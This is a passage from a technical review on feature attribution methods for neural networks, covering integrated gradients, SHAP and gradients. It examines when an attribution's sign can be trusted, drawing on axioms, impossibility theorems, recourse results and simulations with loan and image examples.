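Wu and Li (2024), in *Sparse deep neural networks for nonparametric estimation in high-dimensional sparse regression*, bound the error in estimating a function and its slopes (partial derivatives) with deep networks whose weights have a limited total size. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on the squared error of the function shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of training examples, and their bound for the partial derivatives shrinks as n^(−1/4). Halving the bound therefore takes four times as much data for the function and sixteen times as much for the derivatives. These are upper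 limits, so the actual errors may be smaller. The proof also assumes smooth units, which excludes ReLU networks.

Atchade and Mukherjee (2026), in *PDE-constrained inverse problems at the √n rate via debiased physics-informed neural networks*, note that the usual theory of how well networks fit functions does not immediately give guarantees for their derivatives. They obtain near-optimal rates for both the function and its derivatives by adding a Sobolev penalty, which ordinary training lacks, to the training objective. The penalty grows with the size of the function and its derivatives, so it discourages rapid wiggles like those in the example.

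The average slope over a population is easier to estimate than the slope at one point. In the example, the average over inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 is f(1) − f(0), or about 1.008, because the wiggles cancel. More generally, integration by parts turns an average of slopes into a weighted average of outputs. Let p(x | z) be the density of the feature x given the other features z, and suppose it falls to zero at both ends. Then

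E[∂f/∂x] = −E[ρ × f], where ρ = ∂ log p(x | z)/∂x

The right-hand side contains no derivative of f, so a model that fits the outputs well can also get the average slope right. Klyne and Shah build on this identity. They average the fitted slopes and correct the result with the model's prediction errors:

estimate = average of [∂f̂/∂x − ρ̂ × (y − f̂)]

Here f̂ and ρ̂ are estimates from the data. If both are accurate enough, the error of the corrected average shrinks as n^(−1/2), like that of an ordinary mean. The uncorrected average's error usually shrinks more slowly. Chernozhukov, Newey and Singh (2021), in *A Simple and General Debiased Machine Learning Theorem with Finite Sample Guarantees*, prove a general result of this kind, in which the error shrinks as n^(−1/2) for population-wide quantities and more slowly for local ones. A bank could therefore have some confidence in the sign of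 income's average effect but be unsure of the sign for one applicant.

### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) shows that two classifiers can assign identical labels and still have arbitrarily different gradients.

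Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how large the differences are. They trained sets of 30 image classifiers that differed only in their random choices, and computed attributions for the same images with each. In one set, every network had an accuracy between 87% and 89%. They treated the average attribution map as the signal and the standard deviation across networks as the noise. Over three architectures and two datasets, the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.44 to 0.59 for the gradient and 0.58 to 0.74 for IG.

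The model above can turn these ratios into rough error rates for signs. If every pixel had the same ratio, a single network's gradient would have the opposite sign to the average for 28% to 33% of pixels, compared with 23% to 28% for IG. In practice, some pixels will be much more consistent than others. Averaging the maps of 30 networks raises the ratio about 5.5-fold, which brings the error rate below 1% in the model but requires training all 30 networks.

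Some of this variation reflects real differences between the networks. After comparing the maps, Woerl and colleagues suggest that different networks focus on different features of the same class. Each map could then be right about its own network, but it would be a mistake to read it as a fact about the data. A bank that has to explain a decision needs the attribution for the network that made the decision, because an average over 30 other networks could give the wrong sign.

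*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found similar disagreement in speech classification. Separately trained networks agreed on the vast majority of inputs, but agreement between their attributions was generally low.

### Signs that change along the path

IG averages gradients at many points, which should reduce noise. But if a feature's gradient keeps changing sign, the average can be close to zero and its sign can depend on small details. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows this for one photograph and a black baseline. After the first 30% of the path, the output hardly changed, but the gradients stayed large. Completeness means that the pixels' contributions over that stretch must sum to nearly zero. A single pixel's contributions need not, so its attribution can keep changing while the output hardly changes.

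The sign can also depend on how much of the path the average covers. In the earlier example, f(x) = 3x − 2x² with input 1 and baseline 0, averaging the slope over only the last fraction t of the path gives −1 + 2t. This is negative for t below ½, zero at ½, and +1 for the whole path. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, prove that the sign of IG's average gradient can depend on the extent of the averaging. They conclude that a negative sign does not necessarily mean a negative contribution, and they recommend squaring the gradients before averaging them. Squaring stops positive and negative gradients from cancelling but discards the sign, so it is better suited to heatmaps than to advising loan applicants.

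Myana and colleagues ran a controlled test of what the gradient's sign adds. Their method, Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients, is the variant of IG with nonnegative weights from the previous section. A pixel with gradient gᵢ receives this share of each small change in output along the path:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weights favour large gradients. The test compared this method with a signed variant that multiplies each weight by the sign of gᵢ and leaves its size alone. Myana and colleagues ran both on six image classifiers. The table gives the range of results over the six.

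| Measure | Weights without signs | Weights with signs |
|---|---|---|
| Class score as the highest-ranked pixels are added (higher is better) | 0.41–0.73 | 0.31–0.44 |
| Class score as the highest-ranked pixels are removed (lower is better) | 0.33–0.56 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Overlap with the object (higher is better) | 0.11–0.16 | 0.18–0.25 |
| Share of pixels correctly marked as object or background (higher is better) | 0.60–0.71 | 0.49–0.53 |
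| Largest change in the map after a small change to the image (lower is better) | 0.00004–0.0003 | 0.00045–0.008 |

Adding the signs made the maps less stable on every network, by a factor of 2 on one and about 200 on another. A tiny change to the image can move a gradient from just above zero to just below it, which reverses the sign of the whole weight. Myana and colleagues attribute the better overlap to the gradients of background pixels, which change sign repeatedly along the path so that their contributions cancel, while the gradients on the object are more consistent. The drop in correctly marked pixels complicates this explanation, because it means the signed maps also marked much more of the background as object.

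The test shows that gradient signs are unstable enough to change a map considerably, but it does not show whether signed contributions are wrong, because the signs the variant assigns are not the signs of contributions. Consider f = x₁ − 3x₂ on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). IG assigns +1 to x₁ and −3 to x₂. The output falls by 2, and the signed variant multiplies this negative change by the sign of each gradient. With τ = 3, it assigns −0.13 to x₁ and +1.87 to x₂, both with the wrong sign.

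### Cancellation by averaging

Averaging over examples combines the effects in different predictions, which may cancel, whereas averaging over networks combines several estimates of the effect in one prediction. Suppose income's attribution is +0.4 for 53 loan applicants and −0.4 for 47. The signed average is 0.024, which would place income near the bottom of most importance rankings. The average absolute value is 0.4, which keeps income near the top but doesn't show that its attribution is positive for some applicants and negative for others.

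*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) audited a system in which a language model writes explanations of credit-risk predictions. Income had the largest influence on the predicted risk of any input, but its attribution took its more common sign in only 53% of cases, the lowest share of any input. According to the audit, this was partly due to a real interaction, since income raised the predicted risk when the loan was large and lowered it otherwise. The system averaged the sizes of the attributions before passing them to the language model, which therefore had no information about how reliable each sign was.

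A figure near 50% can occur even if the effect of income is stable. If the baseline is the average applicant, the attributions may change sign only because some applicants earn more than the baseline and others earn less. To distinguish this from a real reversal of the effect, the analyst would have to divide each attribution by the difference between the applicant's income and the baseline income, or compare applicants with similar incomes.

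Taking absolute values introduces its own bias. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, a feature with no effect still has an average absolute attribution of about 0.8σ. Adding more examples does not reduce this average, although it does bring the signed average toward zero.

Effects can also cancel within a single prediction. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example f = (x₁ − x₂)², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). IG gives both features zero, although setting either one back to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1. Cai and colleagues suggest averaging over several paths, which may help in a real network. It cannot help here if the method treats the two features alike, because completeness then requires each to get half of the total change in output, which is zero.

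### The choice of output

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. An analyst can explain either the logit or the probability, and a feature can have opposite signs in the two explanations.

Suppose two classes, A and B, have equal logits, so each has a probability of 0.50. A feature then adds 0.5 to A's logit and 2 to B's. Its contribution to A's logit is +0.5. But A's probability is now

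e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^2) ≈ 0.18

so the feature's contribution to the probability is −0.32. It is evidence for A, but stronger evidence for B. By absolute size it matters under either choice, and an importance ranking would not show that the direction had changed.

Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor. If a feature adds a to the logit of one class and bⱼ to the logit of each rival class j, the first class's probability falls whenever e^a is smaller than the average of e^bⱼ, weighted by each rival's probability. Cai and colleagues prove that, in that case, even a perfect attribution method would give the feature a negative score for the probability. Negative scores for pixels on the object are therefore not necessarily a mistake in an image classifier.

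The sign for a single logit is also partly arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A second network could make the same predictions as the first while the feature adds −0.5 to A's logit and 1 to B's, which makes the contribution to A's logit negative. The contribution to A's logit minus B's is −1.5 in both networks, so the sign of that difference is more dependable for explaining why the network preferred one class to the other.

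### Why common tests miss sign errors

Negative scores can distort the tests for comparing attribution methods. In one popular test, remove-and-retrain, researchers blank out the highest-scoring pixels in every image, train a new network on what is left, and measure its accuracy. If the method found the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall sharply. Hooker and colleagues introduced the test in 2019 and found that many well-known methods did no better than removing pixels at random.

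Cai and colleagues reproduced this result on three image datasets. Retrained networks were more accurate after losing the 90% of pixels ranked highest by the gradient, SmoothGrad or IG than after losing a random 90%. The researchers attribute this to negative scores. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves those with negative scores in place, and many of these carry information about the object because they are evidence for both the correct class and a rival class. The new network learns to use them once the better evidence is gone. In one comparison, removing pixels by the absolute size of their IG scores reduced accuracy to 6% below the level for random removal, as the test's designers would have expected.

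Cai and colleagues also reversed the test by keeping the highest-scoring pixels, so a good method should keep accuracy high. This time IG beat the gradient and SmoothGrad on all three datasets. In a faster version, they retrained only the network's last layer and measured the gap in accuracy between removing the lowest-scoring pixels first and removing those with the largest absolute scores first. On the CIFAR-10 images, the gap was 20.0 for IG, 5.2 for SmoothGrad and −1.4 for the gradient. On a transformer network called SwinT, however, SmoothGrad did better than IG, scoring 14.4 against 3.3.

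These repairs make the test a better measure of importance, but they don't check signs. Removing pixels by the absolute size of their scores ignores sign. Keeping the pixels with the highest scores could even favor a method that gets signs wrong, because an informative pixel with a negative effect that wrongly received a positive score would be kept and help the new network.

Many other tests have the same limitation. Myana and colleagues note that their three tests of adding and removing pixels depend only on the ranking. This ranking runs from the most positive score to the most negative, so signs affect it, but it doesn't show where zero lies. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give the same order as scores of 3, 1 and −1, and so the same test result, although the last feature's sign differs.

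Tests of components inside a network often ignore the sign. *reward-lens* (2026) examines reward models, which score the answers of language models. It ranks 64 components by the absolute value of their attributions, and again by the absolute effect of replacing their activity. It then correlates the two rankings, and this correlation would be the same if every sign were reversed.

Researchers show absolute values partly to get a readable picture from noisy scores. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Re-calibrating Feature Attributions for Model Interpretation*, observe that scores from IG and related methods often switch between positive and negative even among neighbouring pixels in a uniform area. Taking absolute values changes the order of the pixels and gives up completeness. For example, attributions of 6 and −5 account for a change in output of 1, but their absolute values add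 up to 11.

Some experiments do show that signs carry information. Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022), in *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and ranked pixels by how much raising them would reduce the network's error. Replacing the top half of the pixels with the dataset's average value cut accuracy to 43%, compared with 55% when they ranked pixels by the absolute gradient. Accuracy below half suggests that the signed ranking had removed the evidence for the right digit and left the evidence for the wrong one. With all ten digits, removing the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels raised accuracy from 99.0% to 99.6%.

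The pattern reversed when the researchers replaced pixels with the maximum value instead of the average. A possible explanation is that the two replacements can move a pixel in opposite directions. If raising a pixel helps the network, lowering it to the average hurts, but raising it to the maximum may help further. A removal test can therefore check a gradient's sign only if the analyst accounts for which way the replacement moves the feature.

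### When the sign is the easier part

The sign of a strong effect that always has the same direction is easier to get right than its rank. The sign has only two possible values, and an error has to exceed the whole effect to reverse it, while two features next to each other in a ranking can swap places if the errors exceed the gap between their effects. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, two features with effects of 5σ and 5.2σ each get the wrong sign less than once in a million times, but their order is wrong 44% of the time.

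Correlated features make rankings even harder. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one is close to a linear function of the others. Suppose a loan model receives the same income figure twice. One training run might give the two copies weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another 0.1 and 0.9. Both runs produce the same predictions and positive signs, but opposite rankings. However, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 would also produce the same predictions, so the signs are stable only if something in the training discourages large weights that offset each other.

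Some experiments also find signs more stable than rankings. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compares the weights of 75 features estimated from different samples of 2,000 prompts. The signs agreed for 77% to 80% of the features, while the lists of the five largest weights shared only two to four features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), attributions were more accurate about signs than about which features were responsible.

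The comparison of prompt samples overstates how reliable signs are relative to rankings, because random signs would agree half the time, whereas two random lists of five features out of 75 would usually have none in common. If errors are independent between the two samples and equally likely for every feature, agreement of 77% to 80% means each sample gets about one sign in eight wrong.

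## What has been proved about reading a sign off an attribution?

Tests that remove or keep features can't settle whether an attribution has the right sign, so some researchers have turned to proofs. When Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients (IG) in 2017, they could not think of an experiment that separated an attribution method's errors from the quirks of the network and the side effects of altering its input. They therefore listed the properties, or axioms, that an attribution method should have, and looked for a method that has them all.

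### The axioms

IG satisfies all six of the axioms in the table. Gradient times displacement satisfies four of them.

| Axiom | Requirement | Gradient times displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution | No |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the change in output from baseline to input | No |
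| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions | Yes |
| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their attributions | Yes |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | Yes |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features get equal attributions if their input values are equal and their baseline values are equal | Yes |

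IG's sensitivity follows from completeness. If only one feature differs from its baseline, IG gives every other feature zero, so by completeness that feature receives the whole change in output, as sensitivity requires. The axiomatic case for IG over gradient times displacement therefore depends on whether attributions should account for the change in output from the baseline. Someone who only wants to know what to change next has no obvious need for attributions that do this.

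### Is IG the only method that satisfies them?

A path method integrates the gradients along a path from baseline to input. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and completeness, and that IG is the only one of them that satisfies symmetry.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that baseline Shapley also satisfies all the axioms if a method may average over several paths. It uses one path for each order in which the features can switch from their baseline values to their input values. The two methods can divide the same total very differently. For example, take f = min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). IG attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller feature along the straight line from baseline to input. Baseline Shapley gives each feature ½, because the output rises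 only when the second feature switches, and each feature is second in one of the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues thought the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They also objected to the amount of computation Shapley requires, since an image with 10,000 pixels needs 10,000 runs of the network for a single path.

Both uniqueness claims had gaps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the claim about path methods is false as stated. Sundararajan and colleagues had taken it from Friedman's theorem about sharing the cost of a project. In that setting, extra demand never lowers the cost, and nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as well as rise when a feature increases, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and this permits strange methods that Friedman's setting excludes.

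A path that doubles back gives a simple example. Let f = x₁x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The path goes once around the unit square, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient for x₁ is x₂, so x₁ receives attribution only when it changes while x₂ is above zero. This happens only between (1, 1) and (0, 1), where x₂ is 1 and x₁ falls from 1 to 0. The attribution is therefore −1 for x₁, and it is 2 for x₂. These add up to the output of 1, so the method is complete, and it also satisfies the other three axioms in the claim. But x₁ has a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the output anywhere in the square.

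Lundstrom and colleagues corrected the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values toward their input values. The methods that satisfy it together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly those that average path attributions over paths on which no feature reverses direction. IG and baseline Shapley are both such methods.

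The claim about symmetry failed because symmetry constrains a method only when two features have equal values and equal baselines. Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that a path can follow the straight line in those cases and curve in all the others. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) added an axiom that changing a feature's units, such as converting the feature and its baseline from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change the attributions. Among methods that use one path without doubling back, only IG satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

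The same paper gives three other sets of conditions that only IG satisfies. One includes proportionality, which requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. This is a natural way to divide the return on a pooled investment, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it is less obviously right for a neural network. They doubt there is a single best attribution method, and suggest using the less common axioms to judge where IG is suitable.

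The results extend to ReLU networks as long as the path does not run along a kink. For max(x₁, x₂), the straight line from baseline (0, 0) to input (1, 1) runs along the kink at x₁ = x₂. The partial derivatives do not exist there, so IG is undefined.

### What the axioms say about signs

None of these axioms guarantees that raising a feature with a positive attribution would raise the output. The sign gets its meaning from completeness. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, a positive attribution means the feature contributed to an increase in the output from the baseline, and a negative one means it contributed to a decrease. Both signs describe the change between baseline and input, not what would happen if the feature moved further.

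Under non-decreasing positivity, a function that rises all the way from baseline to input cannot give a negative attribution. But a positive attribution does not imply that the function rises all the way, or that it is still rising at the input.

The closest thing to a rule about direction is the monotonicity axiom in the 2023 paper. It concerns the path-averaged slope, which is the attribution divided by the displacement. If a feature's gradient in one function is at least as large as in another at every point in the box between baseline and input, its path-averaged slope in the first function must be at least as large too. Comparing a network with a function that is zero everywhere then shows that if a feature's gradient is positive throughout the box, its path-averaged slope cannot be negative, but in that case the plain gradient at the input would also have the right sign.

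With a single feature, completeness can give the attribution the opposite sign from the slope. In the earlier example, 3x − 2x², every complete method, including IG, must give +1 where the slope is −1.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general result about this conflict. They argue that a method's quality is well defined only for a specified task, so they start from questions people want answered. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a somewhat higher income would raise the predicted chance of approval, or an auditor might ask whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

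The paper treats reading attributions as hypothesis testing. For the applicant, the null hypothesis could be that the output falls as income rises within a distance δ of the present income, and the alternative that the output rises. A test is any rule that takes the attributions and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability that it keeps a true null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects a false one. Each is measured on the model where it is lowest. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Ignoring the attributions and rejecting with probability p gives a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which add up to 1.

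The theorem applies to every method that is complete and linear, including IG and SHAP. It makes two assumptions. The class of possible models must be rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent. The baseline, or some part of the distribution from which the analyst draws baselines, must also lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. Then, for every test,

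specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no rule for reading these attributions can guarantee better results than a coin.

Two functions of one feature, with input 1 and baseline 0, show why:

f_A(x) = 2 − 1.5x + 2.5 max(0, x − 0.8)

f_B(x) = 2 − x

Both functions equal 2 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the attribution is −1 for both. Near the input, f_A has a slope of +1 and f_B has a slope of −1. A test that uses only the attribution must reject "the output falls" with the same probability p for both functions, so it is right about f_A with probability p and about f_B with probability 1 − p.

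The same construction works for any behaviour near the input and any attribution. One can keep the function fixed near the input and change it elsewhere until its value at the baseline gives the desired attribution. Functions that are identical near the input can therefore have opposite attributions. For example, f(x) = x matches f_A everywhere above 0.8, but its attribution is +1.

Having many features does not help. When a model is a sum of single-feature functions, linearity in the paper's sense means that each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Changing the shape of the function for income, for example, leaves every other feature's attribution unchanged.

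The auditor also could not conclude from an attribution of zero that the classifier ignores the watermark. If f_A equalled 1 at the baseline instead of 2, but kept its slope of +1 near the input, its attribution would be 0.

### Why the gradient escapes

The theorem does not cover the gradient, because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the applicant can use the gradient to answer their question when the change is small enough. In the example, the gradient is +1 for f_A and −1 for f_B, so it distinguishes the two.

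How small the change must be depends on the function. For f_A, the gradient at x = 1 predicts the right sign for any increase in x and for any decrease of less than ⅓. A larger decrease takes x so far past the kink at 0.8 that the output ends up higher than it started.

For a smooth function, one can calculate a distance within which the gradient's sign is guaranteed to be right. Let g be the slope at the input, and suppose the second derivative never exceeds M in absolute value. Over a change of size h, the slope accounts for a change of |g|h in the output, and curvature can offset this by at most Mh²/2. The gradient's sign is therefore right for every h below 2|g|/M. This distance can be very short. In the earlier example of a network that fits well but has slopes that vary widely, x + 0.01 sin(1000x), M is 10,000, so even where the slope reaches 11, the guarantee covers only changes smaller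 than 0.0022.

### An average case

The theorem is about worst-case functions, which might be rare. Random functions of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, explained at x = 1, give a rough idea of how often the slope and the attribution have opposite signs in a simple case.

Take n = 2, draw a from a standard normal distribution, and let the baseline be +0.866 or −0.866 with equal chance. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. The attribution is the output at the input, a − 1, minus the average output over the two baselines. Their average is 0 and the average of their squares is 0.75, so the average output is 0.75a and the attribution is

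(a − 1) − 0.75a = 0.25a − 1

The slope is positive when a is above 0.5, but the attribution is positive only when a is above 4, so their signs disagree 31% of the time. With n = 10 and baselines of ±0.972, the slope is 10a − 1 and the attribution is still about 0.25a − 1, so the signs disagree 46% of the time.

The sign of the attribution with n = 2 is right 69% of the time, but always answering "negative" without computing an attribution would do just as well. The slope is negative 69% of the time, and the attribution is almost always negative because a exceeds 4 only about three times in 100,000.

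The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline were always +0.866, the attribution would be 0.25a − 0.134 and the signs would disagree only about 1% of the time. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the baseline at −0.866, which is much further from the input.

The attribution in this example contains more information than its sign. Someone who knew that the function had the form ax² − x, and knew the two baselines, could calculate the slope from an attribution t as 8t + 7. An attribution of −0.8, for instance, implies a slope of +0.6. The slope changes sign at t = −0.875, so it was a mistake to use zero as the dividing line. In the rich classes that the theorem covers, no dividing line works for every function.

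### Trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks, which differ from random polynomials. They repeatedly trained a network to high accuracy on real data and computed SHAP and IG attributions for various features of each trained network. They then compared the attributions with the true answers on whether the output rose or fell with a feature and whether it responded to the feature at all.

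SHAP and IG had combinations of sensitivity and specificity close to those of random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate this with the direction task on tabular wine-quality data and the task of detecting any response on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Some tests were right more than half the time, but only because one answer was more common than the other. The attributions did not beat random guessing, which could also exceed 50%.

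Both tasks concern the networks' own behaviour, so a mismatch between network and data cannot explain these failures. Nobody built the networks to produce misleading attributions either, so the experiments make it hard to dismiss the theorem as a result about contrived functions.

### How far the theorem reaches

One reply is that the theorem tests IG as a measure of local slope, which it was not designed to be. The output falls from 2 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so IG's attribution of −1 for f_A correctly accounts for the change. It also equals the removal effect. The theorem shows only that a share of the total change cannot stand in for a local slope, not that IG divides the total badly.

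The theorem also depends on the analyst knowing little about the model. It requires a test's guarantee to hold for every function in a rich class, and for each model the test gets right, the class contains an equally simple one it gets wrong. Extra knowledge can rule out the second model. For example, if the bank has constrained its network so that the output either always rises or always falls with income, f_A is impossible, and a nonzero path-averaged slope has the right sign.

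Moving the baseline can help too. With a baseline of 0.9, inside the region where both functions are straight, the attribution is +0.1 for f_A and −0.1 for f_B. IG then answers the local question correctly because it has become nearly the same calculation as gradient times displacement. (Bilodeau and colleagues also show that repeatedly running the network at altered inputs can succeed where attributions fail.)

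Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extended the negative results to the gradient. They study how much an explanation narrows down the function that produced it. They start with all functions in some class that make the same prediction at the input, then keep only those that also have the same explanation there. They call the explanation informative if this lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random noise.

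By this standard, the gradient is uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because two functions with the same value and gradient at one point can differ almost arbitrarily a short distance away. It becomes informative if the functions have small gradients and little curvature. SHAP is likewise uninformative about decision trees in general, but becomes informative if the trees are shallow.

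This is consistent with the finding that the gradient succeeds for small enough changes, because an applicant can have the correct slope without knowing whether it holds up to a raise of $50 or $5,000. A bound on curvature supplies that limit, as in the calculation of the safe distance 2|g|/M. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties of a network, or vouch for an explanation over a region around the input. Otherwise, they argue, it is hard to see how these explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act.

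Their definition is demanding because it concerns the complexity of the whole set of functions, and an explanation could help with one decision without reducing that complexity. However, they point to evidence from image classifiers that fits their theory. Networks trained to resist small changes in the input often have gradients that people can interpret, whereas the gradients of ordinary networks are often noisy and uninterpretable.

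Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attributions can mislead about a single, fixed network. The impossibility theorem of Caraker and colleagues (2026) instead limits feature rankings across retrained models. It requires only that equally good models can disagree about the order of the features, and its proof was checked by Caraker and colleagues with the proof assistant Lean. The theorem does not cover whether a sign is right for the model at hand.

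### Advice that changes direction

Even a method that these theorems don't cover cannot always give applicants useful directions if it must also be robust. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) considers a person who can change their features by a limited distance and wants the output to improve by some minimum amount. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if its attributions point toward a change that achieves this whenever one exists. It is robust if its attributions are continuous, so that nearly identical people don't get abruptly different explanations. The paper proves that for any reasonable way of measuring the improvement, there is a continuous function for which no attribution method has both properties.

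The function can be as simple as f(x) = x². Suppose a person can move by up to 1 and needs the output to rise by at least 0.5. Moving left works for anyone at 0.25 or below, and moving right works for anyone at −0.25 or above. For its sign to point in a direction that works, the attribution must be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere between those points. A person there could succeed by moving either way, but the attribution gives them no direction. The gradient, 2x, is zero at x = 0, and so is SmoothGrad.

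Fokkema and colleagues give a separate counterexample for IG, f(x) = exp(−x²) with a baseline of 0. The function peaks at 0, so people who want to lower the output should move away from 0, to the right if x is positive and to the left if x is negative. But IG equals f(x) − 1, which is negative on both sides, so any fixed rule for turning its sign into a direction will mislead people on one side. Much of this problem arises because IG multiplies the path-averaged slope by the displacement from the baseline. The path-averaged slope alone is negative to the right of the peak and positive to the left, so it would direct both groups correctly. Only a person exactly at the peak would still get zero.

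The problem also arises in another of their examples, where a website rejects profile pictures with too little contrast, measured as the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. When the two averages are equal, the gradient is zero for every pixel. For one rejected picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG all produced blank maps, although darkening the background would have fixed it. SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative value. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered inputs, gave either zero or a large positive value everywhere, depending on how the researchers divided the image. Changing every pixel in the same direction would not have improved the contrast.

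The theorem does not rule out methods that give up robustness. For f(x) = |x|, the gradient is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right, so it points toward a higher output everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. Two people on opposite sides of zero get opposite advice, both correct. For this reason, Fokkema and colleagues would put useful advice ahead of robustness, though they consider unnecessary jumps in the attribution undesirable.

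An attribution can be both useful and continuous if the inputs that a classifier accepts form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs contains only accepted inputs. The attribution can then point each person toward the nearest accepted input. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but adding a single quadratic feature can break it. For other functions, Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set of directions instead of a single attribution, so that a person at the minimum of x² would learn that moving in either direction increases the function's value.

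## What do simulations with known effects show?

The theorems show that attributions can mislead, but not how often they do in ordinary networks. Simulations can help answer this because the researcher chooses the true effects. The researcher generates data from a formula with some random noise, trains a network on the data, and compares its attributions with the effects in the formula.

### Coefficients or contributions?

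Researchers have to define the true effect before comparing methods, and that definition can determine which method scores better. Suppose the formula is y = 2x₁ − 3x₂ plus noise, and a network learns it perfectly. At the input (−1, 2), the coefficients are 2 and −3, while the contributions measured from zero are −2 and −6. The gradient matches the coefficients, while gradient times input and IG with a zero baseline match the contributions. Because x₁'s coefficient and contribution have opposite signs, each method gets the sign of x₁'s effect wrong when scored against the other definition.

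In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) fitted a logistic regression to each of eight datasets and compared the attributions for up to 1,000 predictions per dataset with the regression's coefficients.

For the comparison, they used six metrics from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Krishna and colleagues had asked 25 data scientists what it means for two explanations to disagree, and 19 mentioned opposite signs. One recalled two explanations of a rejected loan, in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the rejection in one and against it in the other. All but one of the 25 thought that raw sizes from different methods were not comparable, so none of the metrics compares them directly. Four of the metrics compare the k features with the largest absolute attributions in each explanation, and the other two compare the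 order of a chosen set of features.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same rank |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same rank and sign |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the chosen features |
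| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features that both explanations put in the same order |

Sign agreement can be low even if no signs conflict. If two lists of five features share only two features, and each has the same sign in both lists, sign agreement is 0.4. Dividing sign agreement by feature agreement gives the share of common features whose signs match, which is a better measure of direction. The table shows this share for one of the OpenXAI datasets, which concerns whether homeowners will repay a line of credit.

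| Method | Feature agreement | Sign agreement | Common features with matching signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.149 | 0.076 | 51% |
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| IG without the displacement | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.205 | 100% |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.195 | 100% |

The perfect scores follow from algebra. A logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped function to give a probability f(x), and its gradient is

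∂f(x)/∂xᵢ = f(x) × (1 − f(x)) × wᵢ

The factor f(x) × (1 − f(x)) is positive and the same for every feature, so the gradients have the same signs and the same order as the coefficients wᵢ. Agarwal and colleagues also set their software to leave the displacement out of IG, so they scored the path-averaged slope. That slope equals wᵢ times the average of the same positive factor along the path, so it had to get a perfect score too.

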